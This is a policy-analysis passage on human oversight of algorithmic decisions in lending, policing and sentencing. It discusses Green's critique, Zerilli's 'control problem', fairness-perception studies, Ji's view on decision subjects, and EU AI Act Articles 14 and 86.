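Green also objects that human oversight protects the people who chose the system from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that those who decided to buy and use the system bore more of the responsibility.

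Oversight can give courts the same false reassurance. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

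The evidence supports Green's doubts about overrides in general better than it supports a claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Most of the bail judges did worse than the risk score, and the students in Zurich missed the model's largest errors. But Green acknowledges the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who often did not follow faulty scores. They had facts the tool lacked. Many of the laboratory studies he cites gave people no such facts, so they are weak evidence about a loan officer who has discovered someone else's debts in an applicant's file.

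His argument about blame depends only partly on this evidence. He writes that even if officers caught every error, a law that relied on them would still let an agency use a system that nobody should have adopted. Better oversight might even make such a system harder to oppose.

### Testing the person and the system together

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, though he does not want algorithms to run without people. He would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous, open tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair.

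| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows that it helps |

The agency would also have to test how well people and the algorithm work together, wherever the two would be combined. Developers could begin with cheap online experiments on lay people, then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the results after launch. Before launch, it would publish its case for the system and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.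 For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing American procedure of publishing a proposed rule and answering the public's comments.

Under the proposal, the bank would check whether officers override the model when they should, rather than whether they can. It could plant errors in a few hundred old applications whose outcomes it knows and count how many the officers find, which is a much better test than checking that the override button works.

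A test before launch may still make human oversight look more effective than it will be in practice. Officers in a trial have time, attention and no bonus at stake, and vigilance fades, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The later monitoring Green proposes is therefore at least as important as the trial. Public approval also has limits, because a council may approve a tool whose mistakes mainly affect people with little influence over the council.

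Green, who wrote about the Act when it was still a proposal, found no policy that required anyone to test people and algorithms together before use. The final Article 14 doesn't require it either.

### How reliable the system is

John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that whether human control works depends on how reliable the system is. They used the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to become complacent or defer to it too readily. Ji (2026), summarising their work in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, writes that the problem can arise even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision.

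A model's reliability affects whether human overrides reduce errors, as some invented figures show. Suppose a poor credit model gets 200 of 1,000 applications wrong. With an error in one file out of five, the reviewing officer has good reason to stay alert, and might correct 100 errors but overturn 40 correct decisions, leaving 140 errors. A much better model gets 10 wrong. Its officer has seen almost only good recommendations, so perhaps corrects just one error and overturns 10 correct decisions, leaving 19 errors.

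The review helped the poor model and made the good one worse, but the good model with bad supervision still made far fewer mistakes than the poor model with good supervision. Zerilli and his colleagues concluded that, outside special circumstances, organisations should not use decision tools for high-stakes choices unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task or at a particular part of it. They favoured giving the machine the work it does very well and leaving the rest to people.

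This is consistent with Green's view that a human reviewer can't make up for a mediocre system. The main difference is that Green would sometimes forbid even an accurate one. Article 14 adjusts oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context but takes little account of its reliability, so an excellent credit model and a barely adequate one would both need a way for a person to override their decisions.

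A model's average reliability can also hide groups it often gets wrong. It may be right about 99% of salaried applicants but only 70% of people who have just moved to the country and have no credit history there. If these newcomers make up 2% of applicants, the errors barely lower the average. An organisation would need to measure reliability separately for such groups and send cases where the model is unreliable to a person, which is close to what Zerilli and his colleagues recommend.

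### Accountability, dignity and unusual errors

Accountability is another reason, besides accuracy, to want a person who can override a model. Someone who loses a loan, a job or their freedom may want a human being to answer for the decision. Unlike software, a person can give reasons, apologise and face discipline.

The Detroit case shows how this can go wrong, because the people who answered for the arrest had not chosen the system. The loan officer in the example would be in the same position if the bank blamed them for a refusal its bonus scheme had encouraged. Having an override makes it fair to hold officers responsible only if they have the time and information to use it well. The bank should answer for the rest, including its decision to buy the model.

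According to arguments from dignity, judging someone by a fixed formula treats them as a member of a category, when they are owed attention to their own circumstances. These arguments do not depend on whether people decide better than machines. Green accepts much of this. He cites a 2020 article in which Binns argues that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. But he mentions that Huq, also in 2020, raised doubts about a general right to a human decision.

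Evidence that overrides are usually mistaken doesn't refute the argument from dignity. But a court or bank that lets people decide for the sake of dignity may have to accept more wrong decisions, and each one harms somebody. Respecting dignity also takes more than an override button. An officer who spends twelve minutes on an applicant's file and rejects her without speaking to her has given her little more attention than the software did.

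The most practical argument is that only a person can detect some errors. If a record carries the wrong identity, the software cannot detect that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The zeros in the Allegheny tool were such an error. These errors may be rare, but they can have very large effects on people, and Meehl's broken-leg argument fully applies to them.

Green would reply that if a model leaves out something essential, its developers should add it or the agency should stop using the model. That is sensible for facts that come up often, like whether someone cares for a patient at home, but nobody can list in advance every unusual thing that might be wrong with a file. An override seems most justified in these unusual cases, and a bank could ask officers to name the fact the model missed before they override the model.

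### What people think when the decision is about them

In experiments published in 2023, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested how fair people consider different mixes of human and machine decision-making. Participants read short invented cases about predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees to places. The arrangements ranged from full human discretion, through machine predictions with a lot or a little human involvement, to decisions made entirely by machine.

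Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, and decisions by machine alone as the least fair. Their beliefs about which arrangement was more accurate explained part of the difference. So people seem to want a person involved alongside the machine's prediction, which is roughly what Article 14 provides for.

These ratings measure how a procedure looks from outside. People reading a vignette can't see whether the official studies each case or quickly approves everything, and they bear no consequences if the official is wrong. An authority could raise its ratings by describing a human reviewer who seldom changes anything. As with the forecasters who could adjust a model by 2 percentiles, people can be reassured by human control that has little effect on the result.

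In two studies published together in 2025, Yurrita and colleagues examined how people view the humans who make decisions with an algorithm's help. In interviews about an algorithm that helps to enforce a policy, people's views of the decision-makers depended on the decision-makers' profile, the type of model and the source of the data. In an experiment that varied all three, only the profile changed how participants judged the decision-makers' ability, good intentions and integrity. The profile also affected how fair participants considered the process, because it changed their views of the decision-makers' ability and integrity.

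This suggests that applicants care less about being told that a person reviewed their case than about who the reviewer was and whether the reviewer knew the job. That fits Article 26, which requires competence and training. But a reviewer can have an impressive title without being competent, and a bank that wants to look fair could spend money on titles instead of on giving officers more time. Perceived fairness is useful because people may accept a decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, but it is poor evidence that the reviewer caught any mistakes.

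### Control for the user and control for the decision subject

The power to override in Article 14 belongs to the people who oversee the system. The woman applying for the loan doesn't have it.

For this reason, Ji argues that research on human oversight focuses on the wrong person. Most of it is about whether a judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter still exercises sound judgement with a machine's help. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. An officer could have perfect control over the software and still use it in ways that leave the applicant with no control.

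Ji also criticizes recourse, the usual remedy for decision subjects, which tells people what they could change to get a different result. In Ji's view, recourse usually starts only after someone has fixed the goal, and it leaves out how that goal became the one worth pursuing. When a bank tells the woman that she needs a higher income, it has already decided what counts as a good borrower. People with little money or few advisers are the least able to recover if the suggested path turns out to be wrong.

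This is a philosophical argument from a preprint with no data of its own, developed mainly for choices that shape a whole life, such as a career. It applies only partly to loans, because a lender must be able to refuse people, and an applicant who could "reshape" the decision without limit could approve herself. The narrower point is sound that the user's control does not pass to the person the decision is about, and the bail judges who decided before hearing from the defendant illustrate it.

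EU law gives the people affected by a decision some rights of their own, though most are outside Article 14. A deployer must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 of the Act entitles some of them to an explanation of the part the system played. Under the GDPR, people can ask what data an organisation holds about them, and where Article 22 applies, they can get information about the logic behind the decision and usually contest it.

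All of these require the person to act, usually after the refusal. Green observes that many people don't know how to ask for a human review or lack the means to, and that a remedy can come too late to undo the harm. The woman whose record shows her namesake's debts may lose the flat she wanted to buy before anyone corrects it.

The applicant is best placed to find the mistake, because she knows which debts are hers. A bank could show applicants the main facts behind a low score before it decides, and give them a week to dispute any that are wrong. That would give her some control over the decision without letting her make it. The loan officer would still need the power to override the score, enough time to check her claim, and assurance that believing her won't be penalized.
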